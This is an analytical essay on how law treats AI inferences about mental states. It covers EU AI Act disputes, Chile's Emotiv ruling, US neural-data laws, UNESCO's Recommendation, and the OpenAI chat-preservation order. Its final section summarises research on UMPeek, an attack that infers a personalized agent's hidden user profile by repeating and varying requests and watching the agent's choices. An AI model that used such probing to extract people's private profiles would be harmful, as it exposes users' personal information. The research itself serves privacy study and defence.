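A 2024 EU directive on platform work, which member countries had to implement by 2 December 2026, sets a broader rule than the AI Act's ban for people such as couriers who find work through an app. It forbids platforms to use automated monitoring to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, wherever the data comes from. For example, it would apply to software that scanned a courier's messages for signs of fear, which the AI Act's ban might not cover.

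### Disputes about the wording of the ban

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education. It does not contain the word "biometric", so on a literal reading it covers a chatbot that infers emotions from typed words. The European Commission, however, limits the ban to systems that use biometric data "for consistency reasons", to match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

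There is a reasonable case for each reading. The lawmakers had already defined "emotion recognition system" in Article 3(39) and used the term in Article 50(3) and Annex III. They chose different words for the ban, which suggests that they may have wanted a different scope. But Recital 44, which explains the ban, refers to biometric data when it describes the harm these systems can do. A literal ban would also make it hard for an employer to offer its staff a writing assistant, because an assistant that recognises that a draft sounds angry has arguably inferred an emotion. The Commission's reading avoids this problem but does not cover a manager who receives a report on employees' fears. A rule based on who receives the conclusion would distinguish the writing assistant from the manager's report, but neither reading of Article 5(1)(f) provides one.

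The ban also does not mention intentions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems includes them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes this as one of the main uncertainties and gives the example of software that predicts from an employee's face in meetings that they will resign. The Commission writes in one sentence of its guidelines that the ban covers intentions as well, but does not define them. One of its examples is a system that infers that a student is "furious and about to become violent", which combines an emotion with a prediction.

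The Dutch data protection authority takes the broader view that the ban covers both identifying and inferring emotions and intentions, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. It also applies the ban to people who work from home, online learners and applicants for jobs or courses. Covering intentions makes sense when an employer wants to know which staff plan to leave, since that prediction can harm an employee as much as a report of their mood.

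A broad reading of "intentions" needs a limit, however, because every assistant has to infer what its user wants. If the content of speech counted as biometric data because it came from a voice, any voice assistant that understood "help me word this email" would be inferring an intention from biometric data, and employers could not use it. The Dutch reading is therefore workable only if the law separates what a person says from how they say it.

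An employee who has not slept for three nights might speak in a flat voice. The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover software that labels this employee "dejected" but not software that labels them "fatigued", although both may rely on the same slow, quiet speech. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that fatigue and pain can produce expressions that look like emotions, and that the Act does not define how moods differ from emotions. An employer could use a "fatigue monitor" to find out which employees are unhappy.

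The guidelines limit this trick, but not clearly. The European Commission writes that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but also that the ban covers systems for detecting burnout or depression at work. Depression is an illness, and exhaustion is a large part of burnout. The Commission's statements are consistent only if it assumes that such a system has to infer a low mood before it can detect either condition. Outside work, software that diagnosed someone from their voice might be high-risk even if it didn't recognise an emotion. The Commission's draft gives a similar example of software that infers illness from the way patients walk, which Annex III covers as biometric categorisation by a sensitive characteristic.

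The Future of Privacy Forum also considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a side function, such as a meeting transcription tool that can also detect who sounds annoyed. The guidelines partly answer this, since they imply that the ban covers a side function once someone uses it. A school may use eye-tracking software to catch cheating in exams, but the ban applies if it also uses the software to detect students' anxiety.

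It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that can infer emotions but is not used to do so. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission extends the ban to technology that is "capable of inferring emotions" when a company puts it on the market. Taken literally, this could stop companies from selling employers almost any AI assistant that processes sound directly, since a model that can understand an employee's speech can probably also detect distress in it. Recital 44 supports a narrower reading, because it describes the prohibited systems as "intended to be used to detect the emotional state of individuals". Under the guidelines, cameras that watch for aggression in a football crowd fall outside the ban even if they sometimes capture the emotions of the stadium's security staff, as long as assessing the staff is not the main aim and the staff are not harmed.

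If the ban depends on intention, it does not cover an emotion that a model only represents in its activations while transcribing a meeting. It would apply once the employer asked the model which speaker was worried. This distinction is sensible, but it relies on the employer being honest about what it asks the model.

Another dispute, over the definition of biometric data, could remove most of these systems from the rules. Recital 14 says that the term in the AI Act should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's narrower definition, which requires unique identification. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the Commission appears to have disregarded this recital when it applied the broader definition. If the CJEU adopted the GDPR's condition, software that recognised anger in an anonymous caller's voice might not count as an emotion recognition system. The European Commission's 2026 draft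 cites the same recital in support of the broader definition, and the Commission has the better argument, because the recital also mentions recognising emotions as a use of biometric data, and software can infer people's emotions without identifying them.

### Doubtful science and unequal power

Recital 44 refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't express them consistently. The European Commission cites Lisa Feldman Barrett's review of facial expressions in a footnote on this point. A critic could reply that the Act nevertheless writes this doubtful science into law, because it creates a legal category of systems that identify emotions, sets conditions for selling them, and allows exceptions that make sense only if the systems work.

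In the Act's defence, a law can regulate a practice without accepting its claims, as laws against quack medicines do. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, so a company cannot escape the rules by proving that its product doesn't work. The Commission uses similar wording for a related ban on sorting people by sensitive characteristics, giving the example of a system that "claims to be capable of deducing" someone's race from their voice, without implying that the method works.

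This argument defends the ban well, but it is a weaker defence of the Act's rules outside work and education. If an employer cannot reliably read fear in a face, neither can a supermarket or a police officer with a body camera, yet the Act allows both to try. A Biometric Update article about a draft of the Act, *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*, contrasted lawmakers' doubts about the science with their decision to treat the technique mainly as high-risk. The high-risk duties could partly address this problem, because a provider that has to test its system's accuracy may find that the system is not accurate enough to sell. But those duties do not apply until December 2027.

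The safety exception is the hardest part to defend scientifically. An employer may measure a worker's anxiety near dangerous machinery because a mistake there could kill someone, but a system that misses anxiety would also do the most damage there. The guidelines require the measurement to be strictly necessary and require a check for less intrusive alternatives, which might include asking workers whether they feel anxious.

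The Act also justifies the ban by citing the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students. This reason would become stronger if the technology improved, because accurate conclusions about workers' emotions would give employers even more power over them.

However, the imbalance of power between employers and employees is a poor reason for limiting the ban to biometric data. A manager gains the same advantage from learning of an employee's fear through a typed message as through a voice recording. Doubts about the science of emotion recognition do not explain the limit either, since Ding and colleagues found that language models also misjudge feelings from text.

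A better argument for treating text differently is that people choose their words but have little control over a shaking voice or the rhythm of their typing. An assistant also has to draw conclusions from words to be useful. Both points support letting an assistant notice that the employee is worried while it helps with the email, but not letting the employer's assistant pass that conclusion to the manager. The employee chose those words for an assistant and was asking for help with what the manager would read.

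## Neurorights: Chile's Emotiv ruling, US neural-data laws and the UNESCO Recommendation

The EU treats brain signals as one kind of biometric data among several, but other lawmakers have written rules specifically for the brain. Chile's constitution protects brain activity, and five American states have passed laws on neural data. In November 2025 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted an international standard on neurotechnology (devices and methods that record or alter nervous system activity). The best known of the neurorights behind these measures is a right to mental privacy. Most of the resulting laws apply only if somebody measures the nervous system, so they would not protect the sleepless employee, who only typed a request for help with an email.

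### From the mind to the brain

Two groups of researchers proposed new rights in 2017. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, as Inoshita (2026) recounts in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* The second group included Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who later co-founded the Neurorights Foundation. Chilean senators drew five rights from the second group's work: mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will and self-determination, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms.

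Most of these rights concern what technology might do to a mind, but mental privacy concerns what others can find out about it. The phrase doesn't imply the use of a brain scanner, so a company could arguably breach such a right by inferring from an email that its author was afraid of losing their job. Legislators introduced the restriction to the brain when they had to write definitions.

Chilean senator Guido Girardi began working with Yuste in 2019, and he and four other senators proposed a constitutional amendment in 2020. According to Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, the senators wanted to add all five rights, but "mind" and "thoughts" proved hard to define, and the final text names none of the five. Nobody in either chamber voted against the amendment.

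The amendment became Law 21.383 in October 2021. It requires scientific and technological development to respect life and people's physical and psychological integrity. It also requires legislators to give special protection to "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it".

Taken literally, that phrase would cover everything anyone types, because every sentence comes from brain activity, and such a broad rule would be unworkable. The amendment's history suggests that its sponsors had neurotechnology in mind. Horiuchi reads the provision as protecting information obtained from the brain, not as a general rule on inferring mental states from other sources.

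### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi brought the first case under the amendment himself. He bought an Insight, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity, from the San Francisco company Emotiv and received it in March 2022. According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), he accepted the company's terms and recorded his brain activity using a free licence. Emotiv stored the recording in its cloud, and he could not export it without paying for a better licence.

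He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data, change its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the headset until it had done so. Emotiv replied that he had given express consent, had listed only hypothetical risks and had never asked the company to delete anything. It also argued that the data it kept for research was anonymous and therefore outside Chile's data protection law. A lower court rejected his complaint in May 2023.

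The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. It held that Emotiv had violated the constitutional rights to physical and psychological integrity and to privacy by selling the headset without all the relevant authorisations and before the health authority had evaluated it. The court ordered the health and customs authorities to examine the device and Emotiv to delete all the information it had stored about Girardi's use of the headset. It did not order the company to change its privacy policy or stop selling the headset.

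The part of the ruling about authorisations is hard to defend. The health authority had already told the courts that the headset needed no authorisation, and the only document known to be missing was a customs certificate. In 2024 the authority examined the headset on the Court's orders and concluded that it was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that it remains unclear which regulator should supervise such a product.

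The Court's answer to Emotiv's argument about anonymous data is more useful. It relied on a 2006 law on scientific research involving human beings, which requires prior, express and informed consent. The Court held that a customer who accepts a product's terms has not agreed to take part in research, and that the company must ask for specific consent and state the purpose. This requirement does not depend on the use of electrodes, so if a company studied its users' moods through their stored conversations, a Chilean court could also find that accepting the terms at sign-up was not consent to research. The company could reply that analysing old messages is not research on a human being, although the Court did not accept that distinction for stored brain recordings.

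The Court said very little about inference. Emotiv's headset produces performance metrics as well as raw recordings, and the order to delete all information about Girardi's use seems broad enough to cover the metrics too. But the Court did not discuss whether a score that software calculates from brain signals is "information coming from" the brain. It also did not decide whether brain recordings are personal data, which Belisario and colleagues consider the main question in the case.

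The Senate has passed a bill that would turn the amendment into detailed rules, and a lower-house committee was still hearing experts on it in April 2026. The bill's critics include doctors and brain researchers. Belisario and colleagues report their concern that it would forbid brain–computer interfaces for patients who cannot consent, some of whom have no other way to communicate.

### Five American definitions

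American states that regulate neural data have mostly done so by adding it to the lists of sensitive data in their existing privacy laws. Companies therefore often need a person's consent before using it. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four laws and shows that their definitions differ. Some cover only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while others also include the peripheral nervous system, the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body.

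| Law | Applies from | Measurements covered | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB24-1058 | August 2024 | Central or peripheral nervous system | Only data used, or intended for use, to identify someone |
| California SB 1223 | January 2025 | Central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes information inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana SB 163 | October 2025 | Central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes physical effects such as movement, breathing and pupil dilation |
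| Connecticut SB 1295 | July 2026 | Central nervous system | Excludes the peripheral nervous system |
| Vermont S.71 | January 2028 | Central nervous system | Excludes the peripheral nervous system |

Some of these laws may not cover the headsets that prompted them. Colorado protects neural data as a type of biological data, a category that includes only data used for identification. Companies rarely identify people by their brain signals, so a headset that estimated the employee's stress would probably fall outside the law. Montana amended its genetic privacy law but kept the old definition of the organisations it regulates, which covers those that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Victory suggests legislators may have kept this definition by accident.

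California's law has a different restriction, requiring companies to give sensitive information extra protection only when they use it to infer characteristics about a consumer. That fits mental-state inference well, except that the inference has to start from neural data.

Vermont's law imposes the most detailed duties of the five, at least on paper. According to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a company that handles the sensitive data of 3,000 consumers has to comply, whatever its revenue. It needs consent to use the data, and even then may use it only as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. It also needs consent to sell the data and has to assess the risks in writing. Consumers cannot sue, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general.

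A second Vermont bill, H.814, originally contained enforceable rules against devices that bypass a person's conscious decisions. Legislators removed those rules, and the version they adopted recognises rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought but imposes no duties on companies. They also asked an advisory council to report by 15 January 2027.

More laws may follow. Delaware's legislature had passed a neural rights bill, but the governor had not yet signed it when Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Two bills in Illinois would let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). A New York bill would require data brokers to get consent before selling neural data, as Morrison Foerster describes in *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*. The MIND Act, a neural-data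 bill in Congress, was still awaiting action in April 2026.

### Why typed text falls outside all five

Each of the five definitions requires data from the nervous system, in most cases a measurement of its activity. The company behind the assistant receives the words the employee types. Although typing depends on signals sent from the brain through the peripheral nerves to the fingers, the company has measured nothing in the employee's brain or nerves. If its model infers from those words that the employee is afraid of dismissal, that inference is not neural data in any of the five states.

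California expressly excludes conclusions drawn from text by requiring that neural data be "not inferred from nonneural information". Connecticut and Vermont have no such exclusion, but their definitions don't cover these conclusions either, because neural data must come from measuring the central nervous system.

The rhythm of the employee's typing is harder to classify. Victory notes that even mouse movements might count as neural data under some definitions, since they reflect activity in the peripheral nerves. Montana's law rules this out by excluding motor activity. Elsewhere, a court would have to decide whether recording keystrokes counts as measuring nerve activity.

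This gap is partly deliberate. Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, explains in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) that the Colorado, California and Montana laws aim to protect neural data, not to regulate AI that might use it.

Other parts of the same privacy laws can still apply to conclusions drawn from text. Vermont's definition of sensitive data also includes data about mental health conditions, so a stored note such as "possible mood disorder" might qualify for the same protection as a brain recording. A note such as "afraid of losing their job" probably would not. The GDPR makes a similar distinction.

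### UNESCO's wider scope

Paragraph 17 of the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, as Horiuchi summarises it, applies the same ethical principles to neural, indirect neural and non-neural data, provided that the data allows someone to infer a mental state. Paragraph 83 recommends flexible regulation with stricter duties for riskier uses.

Paragraphs 85 and 86 ask governments to consider treating all such data as sensitive personal data. They also address practices that would matter to users of an assistant, including requiring people to hand over the data to access a service, sharing it without a legal basis or an explicit opt-in, and using it for targeted advertising without prior consent.

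The Recommendation also covers the workplace, according to a brochure by three of UNESCO's national commissions. Under it, governments should prohibit employers from using data that allows mental-state inferences for purposes that workers have not agreed to, and from sharing it outside the business without the workers' explicit approval. If typed messages count as such data, these provisions would apply to a company chatbot that labelled an employee "afraid of dismissal" and forwarded the label to their manager. The European Commission interprets the AI Act's ban as not covering that case.

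The better reading of the Recommendation is that typed messages count as non-neural data, though this is less certain than paragraph 17 makes it seem. The brochure's examples of non-neural data are eye movements, heart-rate variability and skin conductance, which all come from the body, and the Recommendation's subject is neurotechnology. A government could accept it in full and still consider chatbots a matter for other rules. But the words "non-neural data" include text, and text allows mental-state inferences. The brochure also explains that non-neural data is covered because it raises similar ethical and human rights issues, and that reason applies to messages at least as well as to skin conductance.

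Like Ienca and Malgieri's definition of mental data, that reading could make nearly everything people write sensitive. The Recommendation leaves this problem to governments, since it does not define when ordinary text becomes data that needs protection.

The Recommendation is also not binding, so an employee could not currently enforce any of these paragraphs against an employer or a chatbot company. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests that the Recommendation could become a starting point for legislation or support arguments under existing laws such as the GDPR.

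### Are brain data special?

The argument for special rules on neural data is that people have little control over what their brains reveal. The employee who mentioned three nights without sleep could have left that out, but someone wearing a headset cannot decide which electrical signals to produce and may not know what those signals contain. Elizalde Carranza's *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* quotes a UN advisory committee's warning that neurotechnologies can bypass "the individual's conscious control or awareness".

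*Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) argues that a person who consents to a brain recording cannot know what they are giving away, because better software may later extract far more from it than anyone can now. The paper compares brain data with genetic data, which the law came to treat as a separate category because of what it can reveal.

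Both arguments are sound, but neither applies only to the brain. A voice can shake against the speaker's will, and a later model may infer things from a stored conversation that current models miss. The employee controlled the words of the message but not what a model might infer from them, and may never have considered that a remark about sleep could lead a model to write a note about mood disorders. Victory similarly argues that heart rate, breathing and speech together can reveal as much about a person's emotions as a brain recording, and sometimes more.

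Current brain recordings also reveal less than the phrase "mind reading" implies. Researchers have used scanners to infer imagined words and reconstruct images people had seen, but Elizalde Carranza notes that the inferences are fragmentary and many of the studies had few participants. The employee's two sentences reveal more about their fear than a consumer headset could, because the headset would not show that the fear was about a job.

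Some neurotechnology can act on the body, which a text classifier cannot do. An implant that detects a low mood and stimulates the brain in response could therefore cause harm that a classifier could not. That risk is a good reason for strict rules on implants and stimulation, but it doesn't justify leaving inferences about mental states from text unprotected.

Horiuchi would protect inferences about a person's mental state regardless of the data they come from, and would add duties for devices that are invasive or can intervene in the brain. The main argument for this approach is that a rule tied to one source of data can be avoided by using another. If a state restricts employers' use of brain recordings to find anxious workers, an employer can buy software that analyzes workers' messages and get the same list of names.

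One objection is that the law might make weak inferences seem more reliable than they are. Once a statute recognises "mental-state data", a personnel department may treat a score for emotional instability as a fact about an applicant, even though studies comparing such scores with people's own answers have often found poor agreement. Horiuchi replies that a rule can cover an inference without accepting that it is true, so a person could challenge a label of "depressed" without conceding that it described them. Data protection law already works this way, as the CJEU's ruling in Nowak shows.

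Another objection is that the law should regulate harmful acts, such as covert manipulation or unfair dismissal, and not the conclusions AI systems draw about people. This has the advantage of not restricting an assistant that only softens its tone. But a stored conclusion can pass through several companies before anyone acts on it, and by then the employee it describes may be unable to find out where it came from. If the law covered only acts, the employee would have no right to see or correct the conclusion before someone used it.

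Belisario and colleagues think Chile needed no new right. They argue that technology creates new threats to old rights without changing the rights themselves, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. Girardi could have relied on the existing right in Chilean law to have personal data deleted. They also object to attaching rights to an organ, because emotions and freedom belong to the whole person. A law that protects the brain separately may protect the rest of the person less consistently.

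The campaign for neurorights has weakened. Elizalde Carranza lists UN and European bodies that see no evident need for new rights, and reports that the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for new human rights from its website. Yuste called some of the criticism "poorly informed" in Spichak's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (2025).

The argument that existing rights are sufficient is strong in the EU, where a regulator used ordinary data protection rules to stop Budapest Bank from analysing its customers' emotions. It is weaker where those rules offer little protection or depend on categories that most emotions do not fit. Elizalde Carranza argues that the EU AI Act may already deal with many of the risks of neurotechnology. That is plausible for headsets, but the Act's rules on emotion recognition leave out typed text, so existing law may still leave gaps for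 chatbots.

### What would cover a chatbot

None of the American definitions would cover the assistant's conclusion about the employee, and neither would similar definitions in more states. Chile's clause on brain activity would not cover it either, unless the clause were read too broadly to have a workable limit. A Chilean user would do better to rely on the general rights to psychological integrity and privacy, which do not mention the brain and which the Supreme Court found that Emotiv had violated. However, no Chilean ruling has applied these rights to a conclusion drawn from text.

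Only the UNESCO Recommendation is worded broadly enough to include a chatbot, but it is not legally binding and sets no threshold. The most convincing position in the dispute ties protection to the conclusion drawn, because this explains why the employee's interest is the same whether software reads a message or a brain signal, without making every message sensitive data. A legislature that wanted to cover chatbots could write a law that applies whatever the source of the data, as UNESCO's Recommendation does, but impose duties only when someone records or acts on a conclusion about an identifiable person. It could reserve additional duties for devices that enter or stimulate the body.

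Suppose in 2028 the employee lives in Vermont and types the message while wearing a headset that measures stress. The assistant's note, "afraid of losing their job", would tell an employer considerably more than the headset's recording. If Vermont's law covers both companies, the headset maker will need consent to process the recording, but the company behind the assistant will be able to store the note without meeting the special rules for neural data.

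## The OpenAI chat preservation order and how long inferences last

A note about a frightened employee can do little damage if it is deleted before anyone else sees it, and companies often promise to delete such data. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that it normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. For more than four months in 2025, a US court order in a copyright lawsuit stopped it from doing so, though most of the affected users had no connection to the case.

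### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train language models. One issue is how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles, and the evidence is in users' chats. In January 2025 the Times and other news organisations complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those chats. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

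By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May imposed a legal hold, a duty to keep possible evidence regardless of the usual deletion schedule. OpenAI had to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. This included temporary chats, which OpenAI normally deleted within 30 days.

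OpenAI replied that it already kept tens of billions of chats and that the deleted ones would add nothing. It was assuming that deleted chats resemble the rest. In a second *Order* (2025), Wang refused on 16 May to reconsider, and recalled an example from the January hearing in which a user who had found a way round the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the chats that showed it. OpenAI (2025) objected again on 3 June, calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented". District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The court was thus inferring motives from deletion, although for a group of users and not for any individual.

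OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT as covered by the order, along with most business customers who build products on OpenAI's models. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose data OpenAI never stored. If the sleepless employee had typed the message into a free account and deleted it that night, OpenAI would have had to keep it. The order would not have applied to the same message in an employer's Enterprise account, where the employer's administrators would have decided how long to keep it.

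The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025, and Wang approved this on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The exception depends on where the request was made, so it would not cover a German employee who typed the message on a business trip to Chicago. OpenAI must also continue preserving data from accounts linked to a list of websites, mostly news sites, wherever the account users are.

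In an update on 22 October, OpenAI confirmed that it still held some user data from April to September 2025. It said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open this data, and only to meet legal obligations.

### The dispute over handing chats to the newspapers

The news organisations also wanted to analyse chats that users had not deleted. They first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts what followed. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' articles. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld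 the order on 5 January 2026. Both judges thought even unrelated chats could help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair.

These 20 million chats are separate from those the preservation order saved. OpenAI drew them at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, before the order existed, and the law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes deleted and temporary chats.

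OpenAI had compared the demand to an earlier case about wiretaps. Stein distinguished the two because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them legally. This reasoning is reasonable for users' words but would be weaker for conclusions drawn from them. The employee volunteered the three nights without sleep, but not the inference "possible burnout, maybe insomnia". Stein did not have to consider this difference because the argument was about prompts and replies.

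Removing personal details also does little to hide a mental state. The employee's two sentences contain no name, so a tool that deletes names would leave them unchanged. A reader could still tell that the writer was afraid, but would struggle to identify the writer unless the email draft revealed their identity. News Plaintiffs (2026), the news organisations' joint filing, says OpenAI removed so much personal detail that the chats became "unusable", while Anderson Kill considered it unclear whether OpenAI had removed enough.

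In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, also with users' identities protected, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) says the logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

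The news organisations asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted or compressed billions of chats and kept deleting them after Wang told it to stop. OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). In early November the court had yet to rule on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 cannot find out whether OpenAI kept it, as the order required, or destroyed it, as the news organisations allege happened to other chats.

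### Six lifetimes

Wang's orders refer to output logs but not to classifier scores or stored memories. A conclusion about the employee can be stored in several places besides the chat, and how long it is typically kept depends on the place.

| Place | How long it usually lasts | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Seconds, unless the company saves them | The company |
| Cached computation | Minutes to about a day | The company |
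| Written reasoning | As long as the chat, if the company saves it | The user, where the app shows it in full |
| Classifier flag | Whatever the company decides, sometimes years | The company |
| Stored memory | Until the user or the assistant removes it | The user, in part |
| Record that someone else receives | Whatever the recipient decides | The recipient |

A court or a regulator can demand evidence about any of these, as the Times case shows, but an ordinary user cannot.

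Activations disappear quickly because the chip needs the space for the next calculation. Some of them last a little longer in a cache. A language model has to take the whole conversation into account for every word it writes, and to avoid repeating the work it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each word fragment at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models that Holmov and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values that are 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, one fragment takes up

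$$32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

The employee's message is about 20 fragments long, so its cache would take up well over two megabytes, compared with fewer than a hundred bytes for the text. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to delete activations, whatever they promise about privacy. That reason does not apply to conclusions drawn from activations, because a probe's score for "stressed" takes up only a few bytes and a company could keep it for decades at almost no cost.

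Users have a harder time keeping track of an assistant's written reasoning. If the assistant shows only a summary, the company may still store the full version, and an inference such as "maybe insomnia" could appear only there. Deleting the chat should remove both versions, but the user can confirm only that the chat no longer appears on screen.

No deletion setting can erase a record that someone else has received. If OpenAI notified the employee's sister that the employee might have discussed self-harm, the sister would still have the message after the employee deleted the chat, the memory and the account.

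### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

The periods below come from OpenAI's October 2025 statement, the consumer terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025, and Google's 2025 privacy notice for its Gemini apps. Each company can change its periods.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats the user keeps | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them, and up to five years for training if the user allows it | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
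| Chats the user deletes | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days | Removed from the user's account |
| Main exceptions | Legal or security reasons | Flagged chats: two years for the text, seven for the classifier's scores | Chats that human reviewers have seen: up to three years |

Google separates reviewed chats from the user's account before it keeps them, which makes them harder to link to a person, but the user cannot delete them.

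Anthropic's exception is the most specific, and it allows the company to keep a classifier's score for five years after deleting the chat it was based on. It applies to chats that the classifier flags as breaking the company's usage policy, so it should not affect the employee's email, and it doesn't obviously cover the score behind a helpline banner. A company has some reason to keep scores for policy violations, because they can reveal a pattern of abuse. But a person flagged by mistake would have no way to show the mistake in the sixth year, when the company still had the score but not the text that explained it. If someone disputes a score, the company should not delete the text before the score.

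### Recomputation and immediate harm

If the employee deletes "possible mood disorder" from the assistant's stored memories but the assistant can still consult the original message in the chat history, it can reach the same conclusion the next time the employee mentions being tired. ChatGPT keeps a saved memory and the chat it came from as separate records, so a user who wants the information gone has to delete both.

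As models improve, they can also infer more from the chats that OpenAI still holds from April to September 2025. OpenAI promises to use these chats only to meet its legal obligations, but the promise only restricts how it uses data it still has, and users can't verify that OpenAI keeps it.

Correcting a conclusion, for instance by mentioning a new baby, can work better than deleting it, because after a deletion the assistant still has the same text and the same reason to guess. But the employee then has to tell the company more about their life to stop the guessing.

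Other conclusions cause harm before anyone could delete them. If the employee asked an insurer's chatbot for a quote that same night, the chatbot could detect desperation, offer a worse price and keep no record of why. If the employee later asked for a copy of their data, the insurer could truthfully answer that it holds no conclusion about their state of mind, so instant deletion would have protected the insurer.

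Wang had a similar worry, that routine deletion might destroy evidence one side needed to prove its case. The employee would benefit if the insurer kept a record that an estimate of their mood had influenced the price. But that record would also preserve information about the employee's mood, so it makes sense to require one only when the estimate affects something important, such as a price, a job or a medical referral. When the estimate only makes an email draft slightly gentler, the employee is better off if nothing is kept.

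### A hidden profile can show in an assistant's choices

Some developers try to protect users by compressing their histories into a short profile or a list of numbers, which the assistant keeps in place of the original messages. An attacker then has no messages to steal, and no one, including the user, can read the profile through the ordinary interface. But Li, Xiao and colleagues showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (September 2026) that an attacker can often work out the profile by watching what the assistant does.

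Their attacker is someone the assistant deals with on the user's behalf, such as a colleague or a company providing a service. This person has no access to the user's account and isn't allowed to ask what the assistant remembers, so they can only make ordinary requests and observe the answers. The researchers' method, UMPeek, looks for choices the assistant made that the request left open. If someone asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and the assistant suggests only vegetarian places, the user may be vegetarian. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then changes the task, for example to ordering catering. It accepts an inference about the user only if a later choice supports it and none contradicts it, unless the assistant has already explicitly linked a choice to the user.

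The team ran this on 16,323 test interactions with each of three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests per target. They scored the results with F1, which rewards finding more of the profile and penalises false claims. A perfect score is 1. UMPeek scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven existing attacks.

UMPeek's score depended mostly on how it chose its questions. On a smaller, balanced set of 3,072 targets, it scored 0.651, but only 0.281 when it used about the same number of requests in a fixed order. With only the text of the assistant's first answer, it scored 0.003. Because a single reply reveals almost nothing, a company that checks replies one at a time could wrongly conclude that its assistant discloses little.

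Li and colleagues also tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using 20 facts per service that they had confirmed it stored. With at most three requests in total, UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the next best attack 0.180. UMPeek's lead on Google's service is uncertain because the margins of error overlapped. Half of the claims UMPeek made across the three services were wrong, but a false claim could still harm the person it described if the attacker believed it.

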